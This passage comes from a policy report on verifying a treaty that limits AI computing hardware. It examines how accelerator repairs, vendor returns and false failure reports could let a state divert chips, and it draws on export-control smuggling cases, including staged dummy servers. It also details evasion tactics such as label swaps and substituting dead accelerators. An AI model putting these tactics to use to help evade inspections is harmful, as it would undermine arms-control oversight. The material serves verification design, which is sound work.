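At some point operators stop looking for the cause. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a two-strike rule for each health check, used to identify hardware that fails repeatedly. *Guard* (2026), which covers servers that slow down without failing outright, treats three entries into diagnosis within a week as enough evidence to replace a server. A person then marks the server for replacement without completing the diagnosis. Most of the accelerators in such a server could be free of faults.

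Operators sometimes replace accelerators in bulk instead. Oak Ridge National Laboratory replaced half of the GPUs in its Titan supercomputer between 2015 and 2017, according to *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*. A similar campaign in the reference cluster would remove 50,000 accelerators, many of them still working, over two or three years. That is roughly 45 to 70 a day, several times the ordinary rate.

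### Who may replace which part

Customers can replace the cheap parts of a server themselves, but replacing an accelerator generally requires a specialist. Nvidia's service manual for the DGX H100 and H200, its own eight-accelerator servers, lists the parts a customer may replace, including fans, power supplies, drives, network cards, ordinary memory modules and the battery. GPUs are not on the list. The list does include the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip that stores cryptographic keys. If a verifier used those keys to identify a server, a routine repair could change the server's apparent identity.

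The manual tells customers to use only replacements that Nvidia supplies. Under Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), customers lose their support if they tamper with the case or remove it while servicing the machine themselves. Nvidia may send its own technicians where they are available. Lenovo also makes servers with Nvidia accelerators, and its *SXM5 GPU board assembly replacement (trained technician only)* allows only Lenovo-certified technicians to remove the GPU board.

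These rules could help a verifier because they limit how many people have a legitimate reason to handle accelerators. They may matter less in the largest clusters, where operators often have their own repair staff, as Google does. A treaty might also have to allow foreign technicians into sensitive sites or require the host state to train its own.

The size of the part removed matters as much as who removes it. Google's list of components includes both accelerators and accelerator trays, so its technicians can apparently replace either. Nvidia reserves the right to replace either a part or the whole product. If it replaced an entire DGX server because of one faulty accelerator, seven working accelerators could leave with the faulty one.

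Rack-scale machines make this problem harder to avoid. A GB300 NVL72 holds its accelerators in trays of four, so a technician would naturally remove the whole tray. The machine is liquid-cooled, so the technician has to disconnect coolant lines as well as power and network connections, and repairing a tray in place would be awkward. If the operator sent whole trays to the vendor, three good accelerators would leave with each faulty one. At 3,000 to 9,000 failures a year, 9,000 to 27,000 good accelerators would leave the reference cluster each year for legitimate reasons.

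An operator could keep the good accelerators in the building by swapping the tray first and then replacing the single faulty accelerator in an on-site workshop. The workshop would then be full of loose accelerators.

Testing may take longer too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes rack-level tests for accepting new GB300 clusters. If an operator repeated those tests after a repair, one failure would take all 72 accelerators in the rack out of use during the tests.

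### Return to vendor

To return a failed part to Nvidia, the customer first opens a support case. Nvidia issues a return number only after one of its engineers confirms that the return is needed.

An older guide, Nvidia's *RMA Process* (2023), describes the evidence a customer should provide. ("RMA" stands for return material authorization.) The customer collects system logs and runs the Field Diagnostic, an Nvidia program that tests the GPU's calculations, data transfers and memory. The customer should also check the power cables, reseat the GPU, try a good GPU in its place and, if possible, try the suspect GPU in another server. If the fault moves with the GPU, the GPU is probably the cause.

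This is sensible troubleshooting, but it may move accelerators around the facility before anyone has decided that one is faulty. A register that tied each accelerator to one server would be wrong during the test, and would stay wrong if the technician left the good GPU in its new server.

A pass on the Field Diagnostic suggests that the GPU is sound and that software caused the trouble. The customer can still ask for a return by showing that the failure moves with the GPU to another machine. Neither Nvidia nor any large operator seems to publish how many returned GPUs are later found to be sound. A verifier would need that number to judge how suspicious to be when an accelerator reported as failed turns out to work, so it would probably have to collect its own data for the first year or two.

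Once Nvidia approves a return, it ships the replacement by the next business day. A faster service schedules delivery within four hours at qualifying sites. In either case, the replacement can arrive before the old part leaves. The customer then has ten days to hand over the old part to a carrier. If the customer misses that deadline, Nvidia treats the replacement as a purchase and bills for it at list price. This implies that the old part becomes Nvidia's in exchange for the new one, and that an operator can keep both by paying.

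Nvidia can extend the ten-day limit or waive the return, and its *Enterprise Support Services* include an option for customers to keep eligible parts that might hold sensitive data.

Nvidia may use new or refurbished parts for its repairs, so the customer will normally get back an accelerator with a different serial number. That accelerator may have come from another customer's cluster, so the same serial number could appear in two states' registers a few months apart without either state having done anything wrong.

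Many failed accelerators are returned by a longer route because companies other than Nvidia built the servers around them. Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025) cover help with finding a faulty GPU in such a server, but the customer has to arrange the return through the server's maker. The same terms let Nvidia visit customers to check their reported inventory. The purpose is to make sure customers pay for enough support, but it shows that buyers already accept some outside counting.

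What happens next is poorly documented. The only source that gives locations for refurbishment seems to be *Reverse Supply Chains in Semiconductor / IC Industry* (2026), an unverified research brief that relies mainly on one interview with an Nvidia employee. According to the brief, contract manufacturers in Asia and Mexico do the repairs, and a line in Dallas is due to open in July 2026. It reports that international transit takes more than a week each way and that repaired units go back into the stock of spares. It also describes replacements that sit unused for weeks or months because the customer won't stop a rack that is still working. This is plausible, but a treaty's designers should confirm it with the companies.

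The MIRI draft's 14-day notice period could conflict with Nvidia's ten-day limit for returns. An operator who waited for the replacement to arrive before giving notice of the return would miss Nvidia's limit. It could avoid this by giving notice of both shipments at once or by asking Nvidia for an extension.

The draft would also cover repair depots, because it counts broken chips as functional. A depot that received 8 to 25 accelerators a day from the reference cluster would pass the threshold of 16 H100s within three days, so it would have to be declared as a facility. That seems right, since a repair depot contains what someone trying to cheat would need, but it could bring sites in several more countries under inspection.

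### Why a dead accelerator may work again

Some accelerators that operators report as dead were never broken. The fault may have been in a cable, a slot or the software, or the accelerator may have been badly seated. An accelerator like this will work once someone installs it properly elsewhere.

A GPU can partly repair itself by replacing bad rows of memory with spare ones, as the Delta data showed. According to Nvidia's *RMA Policy*, a GPU can qualify for return when an uncorrectable error occurs in a bank, a small section of the memory, that has already had eight bad rows replaced. The Field Diagnostic then has to confirm the failure. That is a reasonable standard for a warranty, but the rest of the memory may still work. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can also switch to a spare memory channel, if they have one, after which the GPU is ready to use again.

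A workshop can also replace individual components. Ensei's *Datacenter GPU Repair*, the website of a repair company with a workshop in Japan, offers to fix H100 and H200 boards for $2,000 to $8,000 in one to two weeks. It claims to replace failed power parts, damaged connectors and whole stacks of HBM, and to mend cracked solder joints. It also offers to do the work in the customer's own data center, so a repair need not involve shipping anything. (There is a separate trade in repairing chips that export controls keep out of China.)

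These are a seller's claims, and some are easier to believe than others. Replacing a blown power part is fairly ordinary electronics work, but replacing HBM is much harder because the manufacturer bonds the memory and the processor together in one package. *Reverse Supply Chains in Semiconductor / IC Industry* suggests that a failed stack often means scrapping the whole module. HBM is the leading cause of failure in Meta's recent data, so whether failed stacks can be replaced affects how many discarded accelerators someone could bring back into use. Until there is better evidence, a verifier would be wise to assume that a capable state could repair at least some of them.

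A cheat could also combine parts from several broken accelerators. For example, an accelerator with a dead processor may still have good power components, which could repair another that needs only those parts. Counting broken accelerators as worthless would therefore be a mistake, even if the operator had diagnosed them all correctly.

### Where an accelerator changes hands

A verifier would have to account for each of the following changes, though no single accelerator goes through all of them. The stages after the carrier collects the accelerator are the least certain, because their description here relies heavily on that one research brief.

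| Change | Who has the accelerator next | Why it is hard to follow |
|---|---|---|
| A technician tries it in another server | Operator | Two accelerators may trade places before anyone has confirmed a fault |
| A technician removes it and puts it in storage | Operator | Software can't query it once it has no power |
| A replacement arrives | Operator | It may come before the old one leaves, and may sit unused for weeks |
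| A carrier collects the old one | Carrier | Working accelerators may leave in the same tray or server |
| The carrier delivers it to the server's maker | Server maker | It may wait several days for the next carrier |
| It goes to a repair depot, perhaps abroad | Contract manufacturer | The journey can take more than a week |
| The depot repairs it | Vendor's stock of spares | An accelerator that left as broken now works |
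| The depot scraps it | Recycler or waste company | Some of its parts may still be usable |
| The vendor sends it out as a replacement | Another operator | It may enter a different facility or country |
| The operator keeps it | Operator | It may never reach the vendor for an independent test |
| An independent workshop repairs it | Workshop, then operator | The vendor may have no record of the repair |

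## How could repairs be used to divert chips?

The two main ways an operator could use repairs to divert chips are to report working accelerators as broken, or to report broken ones honestly and have them fixed in secret. Either would be fairly slow. If one removal in ten were false, the reference cluster would lose 300 to 900 working accelerators a year. That is enough to break the training limit in the MIRI draft, but far fewer than smugglers appear to have moved through ordinary sales.

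### The kinds of diversion

Baker gives the most systematic public list of ways to hide AI chips and pairs each with checks that mostly have precedents in nuclear arms control. He covers data centers, storage, transport and the plants that destroy old chips. The table applies his approach to repairs.

| What happens | The false account | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A working accelerator leaves as a failed one | It broke | An independent test before it leaves |
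| A dead accelerator takes the place of a live one | Nothing is missing | A test that only the genuine, working chip can pass, on accelerators the inspector picks |
| The operator orders more spares than it needs | Failures are running high | The maker's delivery records, compared with removals and a count of the spares |
| Accelerators vanish on a journey or at a repair center | Someone lost, stole or scrapped them | Matching reports from sender and receiver, seals, and inspections at both ends |
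| Accelerators survive their reported destruction | They are now scrap metal | Inspectors or cameras at the destruction |
| A workshop secretly restores failed accelerators | They are still broken | Control of failed accelerators until their destruction |
| A repair brings in altered or extra hardware | The replacement is an ordinary one | Inspection of replacements, and of random samples later |

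Finding a working accelerator among those reported as failed is weak evidence that the operator lied, because honest operators also remove some working accelerators by mistake. It would be more practical for the verifier to test each accelerator before it leaves the site and keep the working ones there, whatever the reason for their removal, than to try to prove a lie. The vendor's tests may help, since vendors don't want to replace working parts for free. But the host state could order a vendor based there to confirm false failure reports.

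To check that accelerators are where they are supposed to be, Baker suggests that inspectors pick identifiers at random from the register and ask to see the matching chips. An operator could easily excuse a missing accelerator by claiming that it left for repair the day before. Baker would limit this kind of excuse by requiring facilities to hold chips for a minimum time between receiving and shipping them, as the IAEA does with some nuclear material. A similar rule for repairs would require the operator to report each failure at once and keep the failed accelerator on site for several days, so that an unannounced inspector could find it. The wait would have to fit within Nvidia's ten-day limit for returns.

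An operator might also move accelerators around the building during an inspection. Baker proposes that inspectors watch the exits and check anything leaving a room they haven't searched yet. An on-site repair workshop would need particular attention, since loose accelerators pass through it every day.

Excess spares should be easier to detect from records, because Nvidia normally bills an operator that keeps both a supposedly failed accelerator and its replacement. The verifier would need access to Nvidia's records, since the operator could falsify its own.

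Transport to a repair center is harder to follow. Baker proposes video surveillance for the whole journey, plus inspections at data centers and stores to catch anything that went missing on the way. The accelerator that comes back from repair usually has a different serial number, so the verifier can't account for the original by waiting for it to return. It has to find out whether each original went to another cluster, a declared store or a shredder.

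Repairs could also bring altered or undeclared hardware into a cluster. Baker assumes that a treaty might require chips to have certain features, such as a unique identifier. A repair is a good opportunity to tamper with those features because a part from outside goes into a server that inspectors have already approved. The replacement might lack a monitoring feature, or a delivery might contain more accelerators than the operator declared. Baker would have inspectors examine random samples of chips soon after production and again at the data center, with cameras running in between.

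Baker notes that chip users may also worry about spies and saboteurs, and an operator might reasonably distrust a spare that a rival state's inspectors had handled. Any procedure for checking replacements would have to reassure both sides.

### How much could an operator take?

The figure of one false removal in ten is an assumption, because no such treaty exists and there is no data on cheating under one. At that rate, the estimated 3,000 to 9,000 removals a year would include 300 to 900 working accelerators. The table treats them as H100s running at the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, and uses their 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen.

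| | 300 accelerators | 900 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the draft's 16-chip threshold | 19 | 56 |
| Value | $9 million | $28 million |
| Time to reach the banned 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 39 days | 13 days |
| Time to repeat DeepSeek-R1's training (about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) | 5 months | 7 weeks |
| Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 11 years | 3.6 years |

A year of false removals could supply enough chips to train a model like DeepSeek-R1, which was near the frontier in 2025, but not enough to seriously rival the largest clusters. Even 900 accelerators would need years for a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run that the reference cluster could finish in twelve days, and many would be worn out or obsolete by then.

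These times start from when the operator has all the accelerators, but it needn't wait a full year to begin. Reaching 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 32 accelerator-years of work (16 accelerators for two years). Suppose false removals add accelerators at a steady rate of *r* a year and each one starts work as soon as it leaves. After *t* years they will have done *r* × *t*² ÷ 2 accelerator-years of work. Setting that equal to 32 gives:

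*t* = √(64 ÷ *r*) ≈ 0.46 years at 300 a year, or 0.27 years at 900 a year

The operator could therefore break the limit about three to six months after the first false removal. This estimate is optimistic for the operator because it assumes that new accelerators can be added to a training run without losing time.

The hidden site would also need boards, processors, switches, power and cooling. Nine hundred accelerators fill about 113 servers, and removing an accelerator from a server doesn't provide another server to put it in. Baker therefore suggests watching purchases of data-center equipment, though equipment for a few dozen servers might be easy to miss.

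The estimate could be too low for other reasons. If one removal in ten is false, the other nine are genuine failures, or 2,700 to 8,100 accelerators a year. Restoring one in nine of those would double the supply of diverted accelerators. If the operator of rack-scale machines returned whole trays, diverting a tenth of the good accelerators in them could add another 900 to 2,700 a year without any false failure reports.

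A state with more clusters could divert more chips. With ten such clusters and the same rate of cheating, it could take 3,000 to 9,000 accelerators a year, and 9,000 would perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a little over four months. As Scher and colleagues point out, better algorithms and data keep improving the models that can be trained with a given amount of compute, so a few hundred diverted accelerators may become more useful over time.

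### What export controls have shown about repairs

US export controls are the closest real-world test of these ideas. The United States banned sales of the H100 to China in September 2022, yet companies in China repair H100s. Reuters interviewed the owners of two repair companies in Shenzhen for *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). One company said it repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. The other said it could repair up to 200 a month. They estimated that about a dozen companies offered the service.

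Two companies that together repair 700 accelerators a month would handle 8,400 a year, close to the highest estimate for removals from the entire reference cluster. This suggests that a determined state could find enough workshops. The first company charged $1,400 to $2,800 per repair, less than a tenth of the price of a new H100, so repairing a failed accelerator can be worth the money even if several attempts fail.

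This evidence has limits. The repair shop owners spoke anonymously and had an interest in overstating demand. Their services ranged from software tests and fan repairs to fixing faults in the circuit board and memory, and Reuters didn't report how many repairs of each kind succeeded. The work is also legal in China, so it is weak evidence on whether a workshop could operate in secret. Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without its support was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically", but the demand for repairs suggests that many chip owners disagree.

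Industry sources also told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. Taken literally, that means 20 to 50 percent need repair each year, several times the 3 to 9 percent estimated for removals in the reference cluster. The rate is probably higher partly because repairs include jobs as minor as replacing a fan. The sources said some of these GPUs had run around the clock for years. A hidden cluster might also need frequent repairs, because it couldn't openly ask Nvidia for replacements.

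### The dummy servers

The most relevant case for inspectors is a US prosecution over servers that allegedly went to China through a company in Southeast Asia. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang of its Taiwan office, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The main public account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

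They also allege that the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working copies, in the warehouses where the real ones should have been. Super Micro's compliance staff came to audit the stock in August 2025. Later, before a US Commerce Department inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) describes one audit in which Sun allegedly supplied photos and videos of the staged servers to an auditor who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that the Southeast Asian company had paid for.

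Only part of this is settled. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and his trial is due in March 2027, so no jury has yet tested the account of the dummy servers. Super Micro is not a defendant. Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations in server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

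*Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) describes two inquiries by the company, neither of which resolved the matter. A 2024 review of eleven export transactions found no sign that anyone had tried to evade the controls, although the alleged scheme was already under way. A second investigation, which ended in August 2026, found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. If the charges are true, the first review shows that checking a small sample of paperwork can miss smuggling when the people involved have falsified the records.

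None of this involved repairs, but the alleged method could also be used to divert chips during them. Switching on the dummies would have exposed them, but counting boxes and reading stickers would not have. An inspector can switch on installed accelerators and spares, and can ask for attestation, a cryptographically signed message that a working chip produces to prove its identity. But a failed accelerator may not start at all, so a nonworking copy could pass for one much more easily than for a working accelerator. The inspector therefore needs another way to confirm that the object in the failed-parts store is the one that came out of the server.

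Other remote checks share this weakness. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is a guide to what export inspectors could realistically do within about a year. According to the guide, on-site inspections work but take a lot of labor. Video tours cost less but are easier to stage, perhaps with AI-generated footage. Another method estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to trusted servers in known places, but it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, where a removed accelerator spends most of its time.

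Avellar recommends combining the methods, so that an odd result from a cheap check leads to a video or on-site inspection. For repairs, the verifier would probably need to start with people or cameras on site, since an unplugged accelerator can't send the signal the cheap location check relies on.

### Why a cheating state might prefer another route

Repairs look like a minor source of chips next to the known smuggling cases. The table compares each case with the $9 million to $28 million worth of accelerators that false removals would supply from the reference cluster in a year. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference for cases whose value includes whole servers.

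| Case | Value | Status | Multiple of a year's false removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston-area exporter, October 2024 to May 2025 | $160 million | Guilty plea | 6 to 17 |
| Super Micro-linked servers sent to China in spring 2025 | At least $510 million | One guilty plea, one denial, one defendant absent | 18 to 54 |
| Nvidia chips reaching China in three months of 2025 | Nearly $1 billion | Press estimate | 36 to 107 |

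The exporter in the Houston case described H100s and H200s on shipping papers as items such as adapter cards. Not all of the chips reached China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that prosecutors said they had seized some and stopped about $100 million worth from leaving. The $1 billion estimate comes from the *Financial Times*, as cited in GuruFocus' *Nvidia AI Chip Repairs Soar In China*. That would buy about 32,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues use, or about 19,000 B200s at the server prices that Chinese traders quoted to Reuters. Prosecutors have since brought more cases, including one over an alleged route through Thailand, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

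According to Baker, a state with its own chip factories could also understate the output of a declared factory, hide extra chip-making machines inside it, or build a secret factory. If the state understated the output of a factory that made a million accelerators a year by one in a thousand, it would gain 1,000, more than the highest estimate for false removals from the reference cluster. Baker proposes countering this with instruments on the machines, checks on purchases of materials and continuous monitoring of what leaves the factory, but none of this has been built yet for AI chips.

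Diverting chips through repairs is also risky because each false removal requires a separate lie, involving a serial number, a repair ticket, a technician and usually a carrier and a vendor. If each removal had only a 1 percent chance of exposure, independent of the others, an operator making 300 of them would have about a 5 percent chance of going undetected. Hiding one shipment of 300 accelerators before the treaty took effect would involve far fewer people.

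Nuclear history gives this view some support. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a militarily significant amount of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to but never did, and the other known cases involved tiny amounts. States that wanted weapons usually relied on undeclared facilities. It is hard to know how far this applies to chips, because the inspections may have discouraged diversion. If so, a treaty that left repairs unmonitored would not discourage it in the same way.

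The comparison with smuggling also depends on how much else the treaty covers. The smuggled chips went missing in a market where nobody tracks every accelerator from the factory to its final site. The MIRI draft would require that tracking, which should make smuggling and secret production much harder. Accelerators would still fail and be removed from their servers every day, so a state with few chips of its own and no hidden stock might find repairs one of the better remaining ways to divert chips.

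Even a state that had already hidden a large stock of chips could use chips diverted through repairs. At the failure rates estimated for the reference cluster, a secret site with 10,000 accelerators would lose 300 to 900 a year and have no warranty to replace them. If one in ten removals from the reference cluster were false, the diverted chips would cover that loss. Diversion through repairs may therefore be more useful for keeping a hidden cluster running than for building one.

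## Can the records show that no chip has gone missing?

Good records can show whether every accelerator is where it should be, but not whether an accelerator reported as broken really was. Accelerators are separate objects with serial numbers, so they are fairly easy to track on paper. Confirming a failure is harder because someone has to examine the accelerator itself.

### Counting item by item

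Nuclear inspectors use a simple sum to find out whether anything is missing. They start with the stock at the last count, add everything that has arrived since, and subtract everything that has left. The result should match what they find when they count again. The nuclear term for any difference is "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − departures) − closing stock

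According to the US Department of Energy's glossary, the difference between the records and a physical count should be zero for countable items. Any other result points to a problem, such as an accounting mistake, and should be investigated. Operators of plants that process loose material, such as powder, expect some difference because they can't measure the material exactly. Accelerators are countable, so it would be reasonable to expect a difference of zero under a treaty.

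The table is a worked example of one month at the reference cluster. Its figure of 500 removals is an assumption, the middle of the estimated range of 250 to 750 a month. The numbers for spares, shipments and stored failures are only illustrative.

| | In servers | Spares | Failed-parts store | Whole facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 101,200 |
| Removed from servers as faulty | −500 | | +500 | 0 |
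| Passed a later test and became spares | | +25 | −25 | 0 |
| Installed from spares | +500 | −500 | | 0 |
| Received from the vendor | | +480 | | +480 |
| Left with the verifier's approval | | | −450 | −450 |
| Closing stock on paper | 100,000 | 1,005 | 225 | 101,230 |

If inspectors found 101,229 accelerators at the end of the month, one would be unaccounted for, and they could use the separate columns to work out where to start looking. But the total would still be 101,230 if an operator took a working accelerator from the spares and left an unregistered broken one in its place. To detect the swap, inspectors would have to compare each accelerator's identifier with the register.

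Even a perfect match would not reveal false failure reports. If 45 of the 450 accelerators that left still worked, every number in the table would still be correct. The accounts can only show that the verifier approved each departure, so detecting false reports depends on how well the accelerators were tested beforehand.

Counting every accelerator by hand each month would take too long. According to an IAEA description cited by Baker, a physical inventory at a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks and usually happens once a year. If checking one accelerator took five minutes, ten inspectors working eight-hour days would need 104 days to check 100,000, but only a little over a day to check the 1,230 in the two stores. It would make sense to count the stores completely and identify most of the installed accelerators electronically, with inspectors checking a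 sample by hand.

### Why a register every 90 days is too slow

Between the 90-day updates in the MIRI draft, the reference cluster would have about 740 to 2,200 removals. Each removal normally changes two entries, because one accelerator leaves its server and another takes its place, so 1,500 to 4,400 entries could be out of date by the end of the period.

This would make surprise inspections much less useful. If an inspector picked 300 accelerators at random from the register the day before an update, two to seven of them would probably be absent from their servers for legitimate reasons. The inspector would have to investigate each one, and a diverted accelerator could easily pass as another recent repair.

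The 14-day notice rule proposed by Scher and colleagues would help somewhat by giving the verifier a record of most arrivals and departures. But it doesn't clearly cover moves inside a facility, such as from a server to a storeroom. The draft also excuses states from listing serial numbers where none are available. Modern accelerators have them, so a treaty could drop this exception.

A better rule would require the operator to record every move on the day it happens and to submit the record before it learns of an inspection. At 8 to 25 removals a day, this would not be much extra work, and operators already write repair tickets. The IAEA does something similar with "mailbox declarations", in which an operator commits to its figures in advance and inspectors may arrive at short notice to check them. This rule would fit well with Baker's minimum holding period.

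Operators may object that a daily repair log would reveal how reliable their hardware is. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya on monitoring what AI chips compute, describes a way around this. The operator would keep its records and give the verifier only a signed hash of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the records. The verifier could later choose entries at random and check the originals against the hash. The same method should work for repair logs. It would stop the operator from rewriting a log after an inspector found something missing, but not from writing a false entry in the first place.

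### How to tell one accelerator from another

The simplest identifier is the label. According to Nvidia's *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (2023), every Nvidia GPU has a visible serial number and bar code, although the position of the sticker varies. An inspector can read the label without switching anything on, but someone can also peel it off and move it, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case.

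Software can read identifiers from a working accelerator. According to the manual published by Arch Linux, Nvidia's management program, nvidia-smi, can select a GPU by its board's serial number, by a unique code called a UUID, or by its address on the server's internal connection. The address belongs to a position in the server, so it can stay the same when someone swaps the GPU. A workshop that moved the processor to a different board could leave the old serial number behind, because that number belongs to the board.

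Comparing the number on the label with the number the software reports would catch a careless swap. It would be less useful against a determined state, because the operator controls the server and could alter the software.

Attestation is harder to fake. The verifier sends the accelerator a new random number, the accelerator signs it with a secret key stored inside, and the verifier checks the signature. The operator can't reuse an old signature because the number changes each time. The operator could still forward the number over a network to an accelerator in another building, so an inspector might disconnect the server from the network before sending the number.

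This technology already exists, but it is unclear how far to trust it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say the H100 has a secret key, but how well the chip protects that key is unclear. They think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states, partly because nobody seems to have tested them rigorously enough. Anyone who extracted the key could use it to make another device pass as a missing accelerator.

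Scher and Thiergart say that chips with better protection would take at least two years to develop. A faster option would be to add a separate secure processor to each existing accelerator and put both in a tamper-proof enclosure. They estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and install.

Physical fingerprints rely on tiny differences left by manufacturing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclosure that generates a secret key from its own physical properties. Cutting the enclosure open changes those properties, so it can no longer produce the right key. A simpler fingerprint based only on a chip's memory circuits could help identify the chip but wouldn't protect the rest of it from tampering.

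These methods are promising, but O'Gara and colleagues say that existing protections against tampering have not been tested extensively on high-performance AI chips. The chips produce so much heat that an enclosure made for a smaller device may not work. Cankaya would not rely on fingerprints, seals or built-in keys alone, and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards would also monitor the hardware.

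| Method | Use on current accelerators | Works on a dead accelerator? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Routine | Yes | Someone can move or copy the label |
| Identifier read by software | Routine | No | The operator controls the server |
| Signed attestation | Possible on the H100, but without proven security against states | No | Someone may extract the key |
| Enclosure with a physical fingerprint | Not extensively tested | Only if its own electronics still work | Heat, and access for repairs |
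| Inspection by hand | Possible now | Yes | Slow, and a genuine broken accelerator can stand in for another |

### When the accelerator is dead

The inspector should first check whether the accelerator is really dead. An accelerator with faulty memory may still sign messages, so the inspector could install it in a test server that the operator doesn't control. A valid signature would identify the accelerator, assuming its key is secure. There seem to be no public figures on how many failed accelerators can still sign a message.

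If an accelerator does not respond, it has to be identified from evidence collected while it was working. Server makers already do a basic version of this. Dell's *How to identify a failed NVIDIA GPU (Slot) with Nvidia-SMI* explains how to find one faulty GPU in a server that holds ten, when none of them looks damaged. The technician takes the faulty GPU's serial number from Nvidia's software and looks it up in the server's hardware report, which lists the GPU in each slot.

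A verifier could build a stronger version of this record. When an accelerator is new, inspectors would check its signature and record the corresponding key, the board's serial number, the server and the slot. They could also take close-up photographs of the board and the chip package. The accelerator would then attest at regular intervals. If it stopped attesting, the verifier would know which accelerator had been in that slot at the last successful check.

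However, the record can't show what happened after that check. Suppose an operator disconnects a working accelerator and reports it dead. Before the inspector arrives, the operator removes it and puts its label on a broken accelerator of the same model. The inspector finds an accelerator of the right model with the right serial number, and it doesn't respond, as reported. An X-ray would expose an empty shell, but this is a real accelerator from somewhere else.

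The photographs might expose the swap if they were detailed enough to capture scratches or small irregularities in the solder. This check would not require the accelerator to be powered on, but there seem to be no published tests of it on AI accelerators. Inspectors would also have to distinguish a substitute from the original accelerator with new marks from repairs.

A register of every accelerator in the country would make suitable substitutes harder to find, because taking a broken one from another cluster would leave a gap there. The MIRI draft helps by keeping broken accelerators under control until their destruction is certified. But an operator could still use accelerators that were scrapped or hidden before the treaty began, since this would leave no gap in any register.

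Another approach is to make a stolen accelerator less useful. O'Gara and colleagues discuss "component pairing", in which parts check each other's identifiers and don't work in a new combination. They mention 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centers, so taking this hardware apart and rebuilding it is clearly practical. Pairing could stop someone from moving a good processor to another board, but it would also prevent some legitimate repairs.

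None of these methods can reliably identify a dead accelerator that has been out of sight. The verifier needs continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from the last successful attestation until an inspector takes control of the accelerator. If that record has a gap, it would be safer to treat the accelerator's identity as unconfirmed, even if its label is correct.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors can learn a lot from a small sample if they choose it at random. Suppose a fraction *f* of the accelerators in a store are substitutes. The chance that one randomly chosen accelerator is genuine is 1 − *f*, and the chance that all of *n* choices are genuine is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So:

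detection probability = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If an operator had substituted 10 percent of the stored accelerators, inspectors who checked 30 at random would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one substitute. If it had substituted only 1 percent, they would need to check about 300 for a 95 percent chance. These estimates are slightly pessimistic for a small store, because they assume that inspectors might pick the same accelerator twice.

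| Share missing or substituted | Example in the reference cluster | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 of 200 in the failed-parts store | 29 |
| 1% | 1,000 of 100,000 in servers | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 of 100,000 in servers | 2,995 |
| 0.016% | 16 of 100,000 in servers | About 18,700 |

Sampling therefore works well for finding large diversions but poorly for small ones. About 300 checks would probably detect the loss of a thousand accelerators, but detecting a loss of 16, the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring, would require checking nearly a fifth of the cluster.

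Sampling makes less sense for the failed-parts store. Only 8 to 25 accelerators arrive there each day, so inspectors could check every one, which would also remove the temptation to divert just a few.

Baker uses essentially the same formula to work out how many chips inspectors should ask to see when they pick identifiers from the register. He calls these visits "diversion detection inspections" and would often make them at short notice and at random times. Very short notice has a precedent in the IAEA's stronger agreements, the Additional Protocols, under which inspectors can get access to a declared nuclear facility with two hours' notice for certain inspections, instead of the earlier 24.

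Checking chips picked from the register can reveal missing chips, but not extra chips that the operator never registered. Baker therefore adds a separate inspection, which counts the chips in a room and checks the identifiers of some of them against the register. If the operator swapped a chip, the first inspection could find that the registered chip was missing, and the second could find its unregistered replacement.

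Baker considered much larger violations than the MIRI draft does. He assumed that a serious violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, out of a world stock of up to 2.5 billion. Inspectors would need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. If only 1,000 chips were missing from the same stock, they would need to examine about 5.8 million for the same chance. This is a good reason to sample each cluster separately and to make more frequent visits to clusters with many removals.

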